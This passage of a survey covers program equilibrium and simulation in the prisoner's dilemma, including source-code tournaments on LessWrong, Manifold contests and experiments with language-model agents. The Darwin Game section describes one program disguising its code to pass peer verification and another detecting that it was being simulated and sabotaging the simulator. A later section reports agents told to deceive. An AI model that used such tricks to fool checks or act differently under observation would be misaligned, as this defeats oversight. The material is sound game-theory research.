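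In Chicken, a subsidy likewise leaves only the equilibrium in which the simulated player drives straight. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer note that this may be bad, neutral or good for the simulator, depending on what would have happened otherwise. With the Chicken payoffs above, it is never good, because the simulator gets 1 and no equilibrium of the original game gives it less. It can be good when two friends want to meet but prefer different restaurants. Suppose each gets 2 points for meeting at their favourite, 1 for meeting at the other, and 0 for missing each other. In the equilibrium where both choose at random, each averages 2/3 of a point, so a simulator would do better by following the other's choice and getting 1.

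In the joint project, two people can start a business that would earn them 100 each, with one of them protecting the profits with a random four-letter password. If the other partner tried to steal the money by guessing the password, they would almost certainly fail and go to jail. But a partner who can easily simulate the password holder can learn the password. The password holder foresees this and refuses to start the business, so neither earns the 100. The simulator would gladly give up the ability to simulate, but has no way to prove having done so.

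In other games, both players do best when simulation has a moderate cost. One player would get an unfair deal if simulation never happened, the other if it always did, and either can refuse to play. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that no quick general method can determine whether simulation helps, unless a widely believed conjecture about computation is false. However, finding all the equilibria is easy when the cost of simulation is low and the payoffs have no ties or other coincidences.

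### When the simulated player has private random numbers

A simulation cannot reveal a random choice that the real program has not yet made. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) therefore studies a simulator that learns only the probabilities of the other player's moves. Its trust game has slightly different payoffs. If Bob's robot cooperates, Alice and Bob gain $20,000 each. If it defects, Alice loses $100,000 and Bob gains $100,000. Simulation costs $2,000.

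Suppose Bob plans to submit a robot that always cooperates. He would do better with one that defects 1 per cent of the time, because Alice would still trust it after simulating it. The robot would have to cooperate at least 85 per cent of the time for Alice's profit to cover the $2,000 simulation. But once she has paid for the simulation, she will trust any robot that gives her a positive average return, which requires a cooperation rate of only just over 83.3 per cent. Bob therefore has a reason to go that low. At 83.5 per cent, for instance, she expects to make $200, which is less than the simulation cost her. Alice has no reason to simulate, so the only equilibrium is again the one in which she walks out.

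Simulation becomes useful again if Alice can trust the robot partially, without the robot knowing. Suppose that under partial trust, each player earns $10,000 if the robot cooperates, and Alice loses $25,000 to Bob if it defects. Alice then prefers full trust only if the robot cooperates at least 15 times out of 17 (about 88.2 per cent). Bob does not want the robot to cooperate less often than this, because he earns much more from full trust. At that rate, full trust earns Alice about $5,900 on average, enough to pay for a simulation.

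In the resulting equilibrium, Bob submits this robot 92 per cent of the time and one that always defects 8 per cent of the time. Alice simulates about 31 per cent of the time and otherwise trusts Bob partially without simulating. She averages about $3,400 and Bob about $17,200. Partial trust helps Alice because it gives her a good alternative to simulating, which limits how far Bob can reduce the robot's cooperation.

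Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues prove that this kind of simulation never creates an equilibrium that is better for both players if the simulated player sees the simulator's move before responding. The simulated player can then punish every move but one, and so reduce the simulator's payoff to what it could have guaranteed itself anyway.

Simulation can help when the players also need to coordinate. In one example, Alice and Bob must choose the same project before the question of trust arises. If they do, Alice can still back out and earn 9 or 10 points, compared with 1 if both stay out from the start. Bob cannot leave her with less than she would get by backing out, so it is worth giving up some points to learn which project his robot will choose.

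Private randomness doesn't help a best-reply simulator in Chicken, where the other player still does best by always driving straight. But it protects the simulated player in the guessing game, because Alice learns only that all ten numbers are equally likely. In the joint project, it lets both players safely start the business, because the would-be thief can learn from a simulation only that the password is random.

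## The 2013 one-shot tournament

Random moves also decided the first run of Alex Mennen's 2013 tournament on the online forum LessWrong. Mennen knew of no earlier contest between programs that could read each other's source code. Entrants wrote their programs in Scheme, a dialect of Lisp. Each program received its opponent's source code and had to return C or D. Programs could run their opponents and draw random numbers, but they could not open files or use a network.

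Each of the 21 entries played every other entry once, for 210 games in total. No program played against itself, and nobody could contribute to two entries or copy another entrant's code, so a CliqueBot would have had no copy of itself to cooperate with. The entry with the highest total score won half a bitcoin, then worth about $50.

Mennen's payoffs were 3 for defecting on a cooperator, 2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating with a defector, instead of the 5, 3, 1 and 0 used so far. The scores fit these payoffs. One entry defected in all 20 of its games and scored 34, so seven opponents must have cooperated with it (7 × 3 + 13 × 1). If exploiting a cooperator had earned 5 points, no whole number of cooperators would have produced a score of 34.

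With these payoffs, a program earns one point each time it defects, plus two each time its opponent cooperates. Universal cooperation would have given every entry 40 points, and universal defection 20. The actual average was 29.4.

### The first run and the repeat

The winner, Margaret Sy, scored 39. The runners-up, rpglover64 and THE BLACK KNIGHT, scored 38 and 36. All three submitted programs that ignored the opponent's code and chose moves at random. Sy's program defected 80 per cent of the time, and the other two half the time.

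Several readers suspected that luck had affected the scores. The two half-and-half players used the same strategy but finished two points apart, and three identical CooperateBots scored 24, 26 and 28. An entrant named selbram then ran the tournament another 100 times, which took a day, and posted the average scores. The table lists the entries whose strategies participants described in the discussion under *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results*.

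| Entry | Strategy | First run | Average of 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinn | Cooperated only with CooperateBots | 33 | 37.08 |
| selbram | MimicBot with an extra check | 34 | 36.15 |
| Margaret Sy | Random, 80 per cent defection | 39 | 34.95 |
| BloodyShrimp | Low-rank MimicBot that defected if the opponent's program changed size | 34 | 34.37 |
| So8res | Long program with many special cases | 33 | 32.93 |
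| THE BLACK KNIGHT | Random, 50 per cent defection | 36 | 32.48 |
| rpglover64 | Random, 50 per cent defection | 38 | 32.03 |
| Watson Ladd | Apparently a JusticeBot | 27 | 28.53 |
| itaibn | Random, with disguised code | 34 | 28.42 |
| nshepperd | Variant of PrudentBot that often crashed | 25 | 26.55 |
| HonoreDB | Test with a disguised DefectBot, then MimicBot | 23 | 26.43 |
| Three CooperateBots | Always cooperated | 24, 26, 28 | 26.06 to 26.12 |
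| SlappedTogetherAtTheLastMinuteBot | Searched the opponent's code for certain words | 20 | 24.24 |

Sy's program scored about four points above its average in the first run. Three of those points came from its own random draws. It defects in 16 of its 20 games on average, but in this run it defected in 19, cooperating only with selbram's program. A player that defects 80 per cent of the time would defect in at least 19 of 20 games in only about 7 per cent of tournaments.

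### How the two leaders scored

Quinn's program defected against all 17 opponents that were not CooperateBots, and it exploited those that had tested it with one.

HonoreDB guessed, and selbram confirmed, that selbram's program was a MimicBot that also checked whether its opponent could reproduce the opponent's own source code exactly. The check was meant to identify opponents that really simulated, because a program usually has to reproduce its own source code to simulate how an opponent would play against it, while a CooperateBot or a random player does not. Although selbram had expected many simulators and a lot of mutual cooperation, the program defected against all 20 opponents in the first run.

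A program's score depends only on its own defections and on how many opponents cooperate with it, so the averages show how much cooperation each strategy received. The figures below assume that selbram's program also defected throughout the repeat.

| Entry | Own defections | Opponents that cooperated | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinn | 17 | 10.0 | 37.1 |
| selbram | 20 | 8.1 | 36.2 |
| Margaret Sy | 16 | 9.5 | 35.0 |
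| The two 50 per cent players | 10 | 11.1 | 32.3 |
| CooperateBots | 0 | 13.0 | 26.1 |

Quinn's program gave up three points by cooperating with the CooperateBots, but it gained about four because about two more opponents cooperated with it than with selbram's. The CooperateBots received the most cooperation. Compared with selbram's program, they gained about 10 points from the extra cooperation but gave up 20 by never defecting.

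Unconditional defection did well because many entries didn't punish it. A participant checked the seven programs that cooperated with selbram's in the first run and found that five of them would always have cooperated with a plain DefectBot. The exceptions were Sy's random player and HonoreDB's program. Nobody submitted a DefectBot, but judging by selbram's score, one would have finished near the top.

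### Why one simulation cannot catch a random player

Simulation predicts a program's move only if the program behaves the same way each time it runs. As selbram explained, a random player may cooperate in the simulation and then defect in the real game.

Suppose a JusticeBot meets a player that defects half the time. The player's simulated move and its real move come from separate draws, so each of these has a probability of one quarter:

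- The player cooperates both times, and both programs earn 2.
- It cooperates in the simulation and defects in the game, so it earns 3 and JusticeBot earns 0.
- It defects in the simulation and cooperates in the game, so it earns 0 and JusticeBot earns 3.
- It defects both times, and both earn 1.

JusticeBot and the random player each average 1.5 points. If JusticeBot recognised the random player and defected, it would average 2 points and the random player 0.5. Against Sy's player, JusticeBot cooperates 20 per cent of the time and is exploited in 16 per cent of games. Both average 1.2 points. If JusticeBot always defected, it would average 1.4 points and Sy's player 0.8.

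Random play is still a poor reply to a JusticeBot, since always cooperating would earn 2 points. Random play did well in this tournament partly because it could also exploit programs that cooperated with everyone. A program that cooperates with probability one half averages 2.5 points against a CooperateBot, half a point more than one that always cooperates.

A program can protect itself against a random opponent by simulating it several times. An opponent that cooperates at random half the time has a 1 in 1,024 chance of cooperating in all ten runs, so a program that required ten cooperative runs would almost always defect against it. One participant suggested simulating the opponent ten times and following the majority, but defecting if the result was close. This works if the simulated opponent faces a simple program such as CooperateBot. If two programs each simulated the other playing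 against them ten times, every simulation would start ten more, and the number would become unmanageable.

Another suggestion was to search the opponent's code for the word "random". But the ε-grounded FairBot also needs random numbers, so this filter would make a program defect against a willing cooperator. An opponent could also hide the word. According to selbram, a few entries found ways to deal with random players, but there was too little to gain from this in that field for them to come out ahead.

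### What the entrants expected

The participants who wrote the more elaborate programs had mostly prepared for one another. BloodyShrimp said that they had foreseen some simple programs but had expected the complex ones to outnumber them. A participant who went through the code counted only four long programs, by selbram, BloodyShrimp, nshepperd and So8res. Seven of the 21 entries, the CooperateBots and the four random players, did not respond to their opponents. Defecting against all seven would have earned an average of seven points more than cooperating with them.

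Several authors gave up these points on purpose. JusticeBots defect against programs that exploit CooperateBots, and these authors thought the JusticeBots would matter more. nshepperd's first design, like PrudentBot, required opponents to defect against DefectBot, and so would have exploited CooperateBots. nshepperd removed this condition so that JusticeBots would cooperate, but later thought this had probably been a mistake because the field included three CooperateBots.

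Quinn was irritated that three people had submitted CooperateBots, since cooperating with them had been a trick aimed at other programs. Two of the three explained why they had done it. One had read the discussion before the tournament and noticed that people talked much more about enforcing cooperation than about exploiting anyone. This entrant guessed that the other programs would cooperate with a CooperateBot but might fail to cooperate with each other. A reader replied that people designing programs to exploit others would hardly discuss them in public.

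The other entrant had written a small tournament in Python, using strategies from the same discussion, and found that CooperateBot ranked fairly high. They also wanted to give the other programs a baseline and did not know Scheme well enough to write the more complex candidates in time. Both entrants had sampled the strategies that people described, which were not representative of the ones people submitted.

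The JusticeBot announced before the tournament may be another example if, as another participant joked, its author submitted the reverse. At least one ordinary JusticeBot seems to have taken part, because Quinn named Watson Ladd's entry as the kind of program the trick was meant for. A reversed JusticeBot would have punished the trick, but it cooperates with every program that defects against CooperateBot, including DefectBot. In this tournament, it would have cooperated with about seven of its 20 opponents, giving up about seven points compared with always defecting.

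### Programming errors

nshepperd's program had the worst failure. To analyse an opponent, it replaced `eval`, the Scheme command that runs a piece of code, with its own version. Other programs used `eval` in a form this version did not accept, so nshepperd's program crashed whenever it simulated one of them. Mennen, who had told entrants to assume that `eval` would work normally, apologised for not testing more thoroughly.

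HonoreDB's program had trouble running on a different system, and HonoreDB cut most of it shortly before the deadline. The remaining version defected if the opponent cooperated in both runs against the disguised DefectBot, and otherwise played as a MimicBot without the safeguards HonoreDB had meant to add.

The last-placed entry chose its move based on the words in its opponent's code. It cooperated with selbram's program because that program's code contained the word "quine", and it would have cooperated with a DefectBot because a DefectBot's code contained none of the words "quine", "eval" and "thread". Another entrant submitted a program despite noticing before the deadline that it cooperated with DefectBot and defected against itself.

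BloodyShrimp thought few programs other than nshepperd's had serious errors. But the choice of Scheme probably discouraged complex entries. Some readers said they would have preferred Python or Java, and one entrant considered testing for random players but decided that writing the loop was too much trouble.

### What a field of 21 can show

Running the tournament 100 times removed most of the luck in the programs' random draws. The three CooperateBots, which had finished up to four points apart, now differed by 0.06. But the repeat used the same 21 programs, so the results still depended on which programs happened to enter.

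Quinn's lead over selbram depended on that luck. A fourth CooperateBot would have given selbram's program 3 more points and Quinn's 2 more, putting selbram ahead by 39.15 to 39.08 if nothing else had changed. A second JusticeBot would have widened Quinn's lead, adding 3 points to Quinn's score and only 1 to selbram's.

Much larger tournaments have this problem too. *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (2025) describes a rerun of a repeated prisoner's dilemma tournament that Robert Axelrod organised in the 1980s. It warns that "generalising from that tournament is a mistake", because any set of entries is a tiny sample of the possible strategies.

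Several readers suggested running the contest over many generations, with successful programs becoming more common, so that defectors would have to do well against other survivors. In the repeat, selbram's program earned 15 of its 36 points from the five opponents that would have cooperated with any DefectBot. Against the other 15, it averaged about 1.4 points per game, less than the 2 points from mutual cooperation. If the five had died out, programs able to cooperate with one another could have overtaken it. The tournament is therefore better evidence of what people submit to a one-off contest than of which programs would last.

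### Playing for rank

Trying to win Mennen's prize was different from trying to score as many points as possible. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*, which discusses this tournament and others, Oesterheld points out that a prize for first place rewards risk. A strategy that scores 100 one time in ten and otherwise nothing can win, while one that reliably scores 90 may always finish between tenth and twentieth. BloodyShrimp suspected that this was why some people had entered random players, since the rules guaranteed only one round. The half-and-half players averaged about five points less than Quinn's program, but in the round that counted they beat it by five and three points.

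Rank also gives players a reason to harm their rivals. In Mennen's game, defecting raises a program's score by one point and lowers its opponent's by two, whatever the opponent does, so the program gains three points relative to that opponent. With only two entrants, mutual cooperation would not improve either program's rank, because it raises both scores equally. In a larger field, a randomly chosen opponent is unlikely to be a close rival, so there is less reason to harm it. Oesterheld guesses that spite matters little in simple prisoner's dilemmas, where players have few ways to hurt each other without losing much themselves, though Quinn's nine-second delay was one.

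His remedy is to divide the entrants into two groups. Each program plays only against the other group, and the organiser ranks it only within its own, so nobody gains rank by harming an opponent. This gives less information about each program, which in Mennen's tournament would have met 10 or 11 opponents instead of 20. Outsiders could also undo the benefit by combining the two rankings or running all the published programs against each other.

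A prize for first place still rewards risk even when the field is split. Ranking programs by their average over many runs, as selbram did, mostly solves this problem, because a random player is then unlikely to win by luck.

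## Repeated games with simulation: the 2014 tournament and later contests

In 2014, another LessWrong member organised a follow-up to Mennen's tournament and ran the whole contest 1,000 times to reduce the effect of luck. The program that finished first most often would win. Programs now played matches of 100 rounds with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, so two programs that always cooperated earned 300 points each. After all the programs had played each other, the lower-scoring half dropped out and the rest played again, until one program remained or the survivors tied. The eleven entries, all written in Haskell, could run each other but not read each other's code, so nobody could submit a CliqueBot.

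In a repeated game, tit for tat punishes defection without any simulation, but it cannot punish a defection in the last round. An opponent that cooperates 99 times and then defects beats it by 302 points to 297. Players who expect a last-round defection may then defect in earlier rounds too. Some entrants used simulation to address this weakness, and others used it to find the best moment to defect.

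### Asking what would happen after a defection

To run its opponent, a program had to supply a history of the match, and the history did not have to be true. Suppose both programs have cooperated for nine rounds. Before choosing its tenth move, a program can do the following:

1. It adds an invented tenth round in which it defects and the opponent cooperates, and runs the opponent on this history to see its move in round 11.
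2. It repeats the simulation with a tenth round in which both cooperate.
3. If the opponent defects only after the invented defection, it punishes defection, so the program cooperates. If the opponent cooperates both times, the program can defect and earn 5.

In a repeated game, the opponent responds to a record of past moves, so a simulator can run the opponent on any made-up record to test whether it would tolerate defection. This is harder in a one-shot game, because the opponent responds to the simulator's program.

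These simulations also end without a random stop, because each one covers a later round and the game has only 100 rounds. The number of calls could still become enormous, since each of the two simulations may start two more. The number stays small when both programs defect permanently after any defection, because the simulation with the invented defection then returns a move immediately.

### Five of the programs

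CheeseBot had the most elaborate rules of the five. It went through this list and used the first rule that applied:

1. If the opponent defected in the previous round, defect.
2. If the opponent would cooperate with DefectBot, defect.
3. If the opponent would punish a defection now, cooperate.
4. If the opponent behaves like a program that copies its counterpart, cooperate.
5. In the last round, cooperate.
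6. Otherwise, defect.

Its author wanted a program that no opponent could push below 300 points without losing points itself.

DavidMonRoBot used a timed test to identify simulators. It played tit for tat with opponents that passed and looked a few rounds ahead for ways to exploit those that failed. Only three of its opponents counted as non-simulators, and its author concluded that plain tit for tat would have done about as well.

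VeryOpportunisticFarseerBot ran the two simulations above in each round before the last. It defected if the opponent would not punish it or if a simulation failed to finish. Once either player had defected, the bot defected for the rest of the match. In the last round, it ran further simulations to check whether the opponent punished late defections, and it defected if the opponent did not.

In most rounds, TatForTit simulated the opponent's move in the next round and played that move itself, so it could respond to a defection before it happened. The simulation relied on an invented history, which TatForTit's author meant to show TatForTit cooperating and the opponent playing as predicted. The author swapped the two moves by mistake and noticed only after submitting.

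SimHatingTitForTat did not use simulation. It played tit for tat as long as its opponent's moves had also followed tit for tat, and otherwise defected for the rest of the game. Its author meant this to counter programs that used simulation to find profitable moments to defect.

| Program | Response to a defection | Treatment of an opponent that always cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| CheeseBot | Defects in the next round | Exploits it |
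| DavidMonRoBot | Usually copies it once | Exploits it |
| VeryOpportunisticFarseerBot | Defects for the rest of the match | Exploits it |
| TatForTit | Defects within two rounds | Cooperates |
| SimHatingTitForTat | Defects for good if the move departs from tit for tat | Cooperates |

### A three-way tie and 32 late betrayals

In 963 of the 1,000 runs, CheeseBot, DavidMonRoBot and VeryOpportunisticFarseerBot reached the last stage, cooperated with each other in every round and tied for first place. CheeseBot and DavidMonRoBot also shared first place in five other runs, so they were joint winners overall, with 968 first-place finishes each.

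A DefectBot would probably have finished near the top in 2013, but the one that entered in 2014 never got past the first stage. Most of the other programs cooperated with each other and earned about 300 points a match, while a DefectBot could exploit a retaliating opponent only once and then earned 1 point a round. Pip, a program of almost 500 lines that sorted its opponents into types such as "Extortionist", never got past the first stage either. When the organiser later ran each program against a copy of itself, Pip defected throughout.

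SimHatingTitForTat had the second-highest average score in the first stage, behind CheeseBot, so a program could do well without simulating. But it was usually eliminated in the second stage, where the surviving programs' scores were so close that the few points it lost to last-round defections mattered. DavidMonRoBot, for example, cooperated with it for 99 rounds and then defected.

TatForTit won the remaining 32 runs. It usually missed the second stage by a small margin, partly because VeryOpportunisticFarseerBot defected against it in round 1 and the two then defected for the rest of their match. In these 32 runs, though, it took VeryOpportunisticFarseerBot's place among the survivors, thanks to the erratic play of Pip and AnderBot, an entry that sometimes defected at random. It then met CheeseBot and DavidMonRoBot in the third stage, with the same result each time:

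| Match | Score | First defection |
|---|---|---|
| TatForTit against CheeseBot | 298–293 | TatForTit, round 98 |
| TatForTit against DavidMonRoBot | 300–295 | TatForTit, round 99 |
| CheeseBot against DavidMonRoBot | 300–300 | None |

TatForTit's total was 598, DavidMonRoBot's 595 and CheeseBot's 593. CheeseBot dropped out, and TatForTit beat DavidMonRoBot by 300 to 295 again in the final.

TatForTit's defections lowered its opponents' scores without raising its own. If it had cooperated throughout, it would have earned 300 points from each match, and the three programs would have tied on 600. Defecting against CheeseBot lowered TatForTit's score by 2 points and CheeseBot's by 7. Defecting against DavidMonRoBot left TatForTit's score unchanged and lowered its opponent's by 5. This turned a three-way tie into a win, though a player trying only to maximize its points would have had no reason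 to do it. CheeseBot's author had expected the program to predict the defection and defect first, in round 97, and did not know why it hadn't.

### Punishing a defection in advance

A program that can foresee a defection in round 100 can punish it in an earlier round. SimpleTFTseer, an entry by VeryOpportunisticFarseerBot's author, did this from the start of the match. In each round before the last, it simulated the opponent's move in round 100, using an invented history of constant cooperation, and played the same move. The author had asked the organiser to replace SimpleTFTseer, but both programs ended up in the tournament.

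SimpleTFTseer did not simulate in the last round, so DavidMonRoBot would treat it as a non-simulator and defect in that round. SimpleTFTseer predicted this and defected in round 1, and the match collapsed into mutual defection. DavidMonRoBot would have gained 2 points by defecting in the last round, but it lost about 200 because of SimpleTFTseer's response. SimpleTFTseer lost nearly as much by punishing the defection early.

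In the discussion of the results, a participant described a strategy that waits until round 98:

```
LateCheckBot(opponent, history):
    if either player has ever defected, defect
    if this is round 98:
        run the opponent in round 99, as if both cooperate in round 98
        run the opponent in round 100, as if both cooperate in 98 and 99
        if either run returns defection or takes too long, defect
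    cooperate
```

Two copies of this program, which the participant did not name, cooperate in every round and earn 300 points each. In round 98, each copy simulates the other's play in rounds 99 and 100. The simulated copy detects no defection and cooperates without simulating anything.

The participant argued that no opponent can do better than this. If the opponent's moves are predictable, there are two ways to deviate:

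- The opponent defects first in round n, where n is 98 or lower. It gains 2 points in that round and then earns at most 1 point instead of 3 in each of the 100 − n rounds that remain. Since at least two rounds remain, it loses at least 4 points. Its best choice is round 98, which gives it 298.
- The opponent cooperates through round 98 but would defect in round 99 or 100. LateCheckBot foresees this and defects in round 98, so the opponent earns 291 points from the first 97 rounds, 0 in round 98 and at most 1 in each of the last two, for a total of 293. If it expects the punishment and defects in round 98 too, it gets 294.

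Both totals are below 300, so two LateCheckBots are an equilibrium. The choice of round 98 matters because if the program made its check in round 99 and looked only at round 100, an opponent could defect in round 99 and earn 294 + 5 + 1 = 300, which is no worse than cooperating. TatForTit used this defection against DavidMonRoBot.

### Where the argument fails

The check cannot reliably predict a random opponent. Suppose an opponent cooperates until the last round and then defects with probability 1/2. A quarter of the time, it cooperates in the simulation and defects in the real match, scoring 302 points. Half the time, it defects in the simulation, and LateCheckBot ends the cooperation in round 98. If the opponent then defects in the last two rounds, it averages 297 points overall and LateCheckBot averages 298.25. Both score less than the 300 points they would get by always cooperating,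 so the opponent gains nothing by defecting at random. An opponent that defects at random early in the match lowers LateCheckBot's score far more, because LateCheckBot never cooperates again after a defection.

Slow opponents cause a smaller loss. If an opponent willing to cooperate takes too long in the simulation, LateCheckBot defects in round 98 and the match typically ends 298–293. VeryOpportunisticFarseerBot, which defected after a failed simulation in any round, could lose about 200 points this way.

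The argument also assumes that players try to maximize their own points. An opponent designed to outrank LateCheckBot can defect in round 98 and win 298–293, the score by which TatForTit beat CheeseBot. And LateCheckBot gives up the chance to exploit simple programs. It earns 300 points from CooperateBot, while DefectBot would earn 500.

Simulation also supports unfair equilibria. The same participant gave the example of ExtortionBot, which defects for 80 rounds and then cooperates for 20, but only if the opponent cooperated in all of the first 80. The opponent can earn 100 points either by cooperating for 80 rounds and then defecting for 20, or by always defecting. WeakBot does the former after checking by simulation that ExtortionBot will cooperate in the last 20 rounds. ExtortionBot earns 400 points and WeakBot 100, and neither can gain by switching to another program.

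### A simulator among clones

*The Darwin Game*, a contest on the same forum in 2020, used a game closer to Chicken. In each turn, both programs chose a whole number from 0 to 5. If the numbers added up to 5 or less, each program earned its own number. Otherwise, neither earned anything. The best a pair could do was to alternate between playing 3 and 2, with one program playing 3 while the other played 2. Each entrant started with 100 copies of their program, and a program's share of all the points in one round became its share of the population in the next. Programs could read and run each other, and two copies of the same program automatically earned the maximum between them.

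Ten entrants agreed to submit clones: programs with shared code that would recognise each other, cooperate until round 90 and grow steadily more aggressive towards everyone else. After round 90, each could do as it liked. Eight kept the agreement and one submitted nothing. The tenth, a participant called Multicore, submitted EarlyBirdMimicBot, which passed as a clone but played differently. (It is unrelated to So8res's MimicBots.)

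The clones compared the shared part of their source code line by line. Multicore found a character that the comparison treated as the end of a line but Python did not, and put it in a comment in place of the usual line breaks. The shared code still passed the other clones' comparison, but when the program ran, Python skipped half of that code as one long comment and carried out Multicore's instructions instead. The comparison failed because a program could pass it and still behave differently, whereas CliqueBot fails because programs that behave alike can have different texts.

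EarlyBirdMimicBot could also simulate its opponents. It tried every sequence of 2s and 3s for the next few turns and chose the one that earned the most. To make use of this, Multicore persuaded two people without time for a serious entry to submit PasswordBots. These opened with two 3s, and if the opponent answered with two 2s, they conceded the larger share for the rest of the match.

*The Darwin Game* reports that EarlyBirdMimicBot took the lead between rounds 21 and 40 and eventually displaced every other program. The win is weak evidence for simulation. Multicore had been so cautious about running unknown code that the program simulated only the PasswordBots, and Multicore later concluded that it had not needed simulation. One commenter on an earlier unofficial run gave another reason for its lead: the clones attacked everyone else but left EarlyBirdMimicBot alone, while it kept cooperating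 with both sides.

An entry called AbstractSpyTreeBot, whose author had published its code, ran its opponents to predict their moves. MeasureBot exploited this with malware. When it detected that it was being simulated, it searched the running programs for the simulator and replaced that program's method for choosing moves with one that always returned 0. In the real match, MeasureBot opened with 2 or 3 and then played 5 every turn, winning by roughly 500 points to 0 according to *The Darwin Game*. In theory, a simulation gives the simulator only a move, but in Python the simulated code could also alter the simulator. The organiser of the 2014 tournament had chosen Haskell partly because its type system made it easy to restrict what programs could do.

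Some entrants wanted opponents to simulate their programs. The clones and a program called BendBot avoided random moves so that simulators could predict them and cooperate efficiently. Multicore thought that most good programs would be random, because two predictable programs can get stuck choosing the same number over and over.

### Programs of 240 characters

Isaac King later ran contests on the prediction market site Manifold, where users could bet on the entries. In the first, *Which <=240 character program wins the iterated prisoner's dilemma?*, entrants wrote JavaScript programs that could read their opponents' code and run it on invented histories. Matches lasted a random number of games from 1 to 100, with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and each program's score for a match was its average per game. King rejected eight of the 62 entries before the start, mostly because they altered variables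 outside their own code, and removed twelve more for errors during play. The remaining 42 played each other and themselves, so universal cooperation would have given each of them 84 points.

| Entry | Score |
|---|---|
| Multicore's simulator | 85.5 |
| Benjamin Cosman's program, with fixed responses to particular opponents | 80.0 |
| Daniel Filan's program | 76.7 |
| Tit for tat | 66.2 |
| Average of all 42 | 59.5 |
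| DefectBot | 57.0 |
| CooperateBot | 42.3 |

Multicore's program ran three simulations before each move to check what the opponent would do now, what it would do next if the program defected, and what it would do after a second defection. If the opponent cooperated in the first simulation and defected in the other two, the program played tit for tat. Otherwise it defected. Tit for tat and grim trigger passed this test, while CooperateBot and DefectBot failed. A program that cooperated at random half the time would pass only one time in eight, so Multicore's program defected against it in most games. Random players had taken the top three places in the first run of 2013, but they finished near the bottom in this tournament.

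Some entries tried to detect simulation by checking for signs of the function King had supplied for running opponents, which differed slightly from the code that ran the real games. Multicore fit a copy of the tournament's own code into the 240 characters instead of using that function, so the simulated opponents detected nothing unusual.

The winner, Multicore, also benefited from four entries that cooperated only with particular programs, including the winning one. Multicore had not arranged this. One user had submitted three of the four to bet on the program they favoured. If the four would otherwise have defected, they added about eight points to Multicore's score, which would have been below 84 without them. Multicore calculated that the top five would have finished in the same order without such help.

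In a second contest, King banned collusion between players. Each entrant submitted a new program in each of three rounds, and programs from earlier rounds stayed in the field. The new system ran each program in isolation to keep programs from interfering with each other, but this made simulation much slower. Multicore told Manifold users that simulations of even simple programs regularly exceeded a limit of 200 milliseconds. The new rules also gave a program 3 points if its opponent failed to answer, whichever move the program had made. A program could therefore raise its score from 1 to 3 by stalling a defector, which Mennen's payoffs had been designed to avoid.

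### Language models as authors and readers

More recent experiments let language models write the programs. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025), researchers told models to be aggressive, cooperative or neutral and had them write strategies in plain language. The strategies were then turned into Python programs that played 1,000-round matches. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) extends the method to 9,216 programs by three models, half written with a selfish attitude and half with a collective one. Those programs choose their moves based on the history of play and cannot inspect each other.

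Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested whether models could also read strategies. They gave models the code of 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate with CooperateBot for ten rounds in a row. JusticeBot checks the same thing by running its opponent, whereas the models had to read the code. The best model, o4-mini, was right 87.6 per cent of the time, and still 84.2 per cent after the researchers replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. Models made more mistakes with programs that used random numbers. The researchers found the correct answers by running the programs, so simulation is the better method for this question whenever the opponent is predictable and safe to run.

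In a second experiment, agents based on the model Kimi-K2 wrote programs that played against each other. Each pair of agents went through ten rounds of writing, and each program played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Before rewriting its program, an agent saw its opponent's previous one. Some agents were told only to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to deceive where it helped.

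The programs inspected their opponents' code most in the first round of writing and much less afterwards. The agents still responded to each other. Another model, used to judge the programs, classified fewer than 10 per cent of the later ones as showing no reaction to the opponent's previous program. The agents themselves read the code between rounds, and their programs became simpler, mostly variants of tit for tat. Deceptive agents attempted the most exploitation but did not score much better than their opponents. When Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner simulated populations in which successful types spread, both an entirely cooperative and an entirely deceptive population were stable. In another game, where players collect coins on a grid, the agents that only maximised their payoff took over. Tit for tat is common in the models' training data, which may explain part of the difference.

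*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes using language models as approximate interpreters of an opponent's program. In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, Glass (2026) replaces programs with strategies written in plain language. A model reads both players' texts and decides what each player does. One player at a time has 60 units and either shares them equally or takes them all. Each extra unit adds fewer points than the last, so a player who takes everything gains 0.68 points compared with sharing, and the other player loses 3.43. Over two turns, one in each role, every pair of strategies plays a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 7.54, 6.87, 4.11 and 3.43.

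Glass entered nine strategies, and several correspond to programs described earlier:

| Strategy | Rule | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror | Share if the other would share with Mirror | 59.06 |
| Cooperation coalition | Share only with cooperators that do not also share with defectors | 59.01 |
| Chivalry | Do what the other would do to an unconditional sharer | 57.65 |
| Generous | Always share | 48.08 |
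| Selfish | Always take | 40.43 |

The other four, all conditional, scored between 52.86 and 56.30. Chivalry states JusticeBot's rule in words, and the coalition strategy resembles PrudentBot. Like those programs, the two do not cooperate with each other, because they treat an unconditional cooperator differently. The coalition strategy took from four strategies that shared with it, while Chivalry was the only strategy that shares with others but took from the coalition. Without Chivalry, the coalition strategy would have beaten Mirror by 2.7 points.

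Glass also simulated populations in which higher-scoring strategies became more common. With strong selection, the coalition survived and Generous went extinct in about 80 per cent of 2,000 random starting populations. In the rest, both Chivalry and Generous survived.

Mirror is the naive copying rule. When two programs both use it by simulating each other, neither ever returns a move. A language model reads the two texts and picks one of the two consistent answers, mutual sharing or mutual taking, without following the chain of simulations. All three models that Glass tried picked sharing. Glass attributes this to the models rather than the strategy, since Mirror's rule also allows mutual taking.

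## Superrationality and acausal cooperation

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, in *Metamagical Themas* (1985), argued that people can reach mutual cooperation by reasoning alone, even in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma where nobody can read or run anybody else. His argument, which first appeared in *Scientific American* in 1983, goes as follows:

1. A valid argument convinces every rational thinker, just as everyone who correctly divides 507 by 13 gets 39.
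2. Both players face the same game, so if reason favours a move for one of them, it favours the same move for the other.
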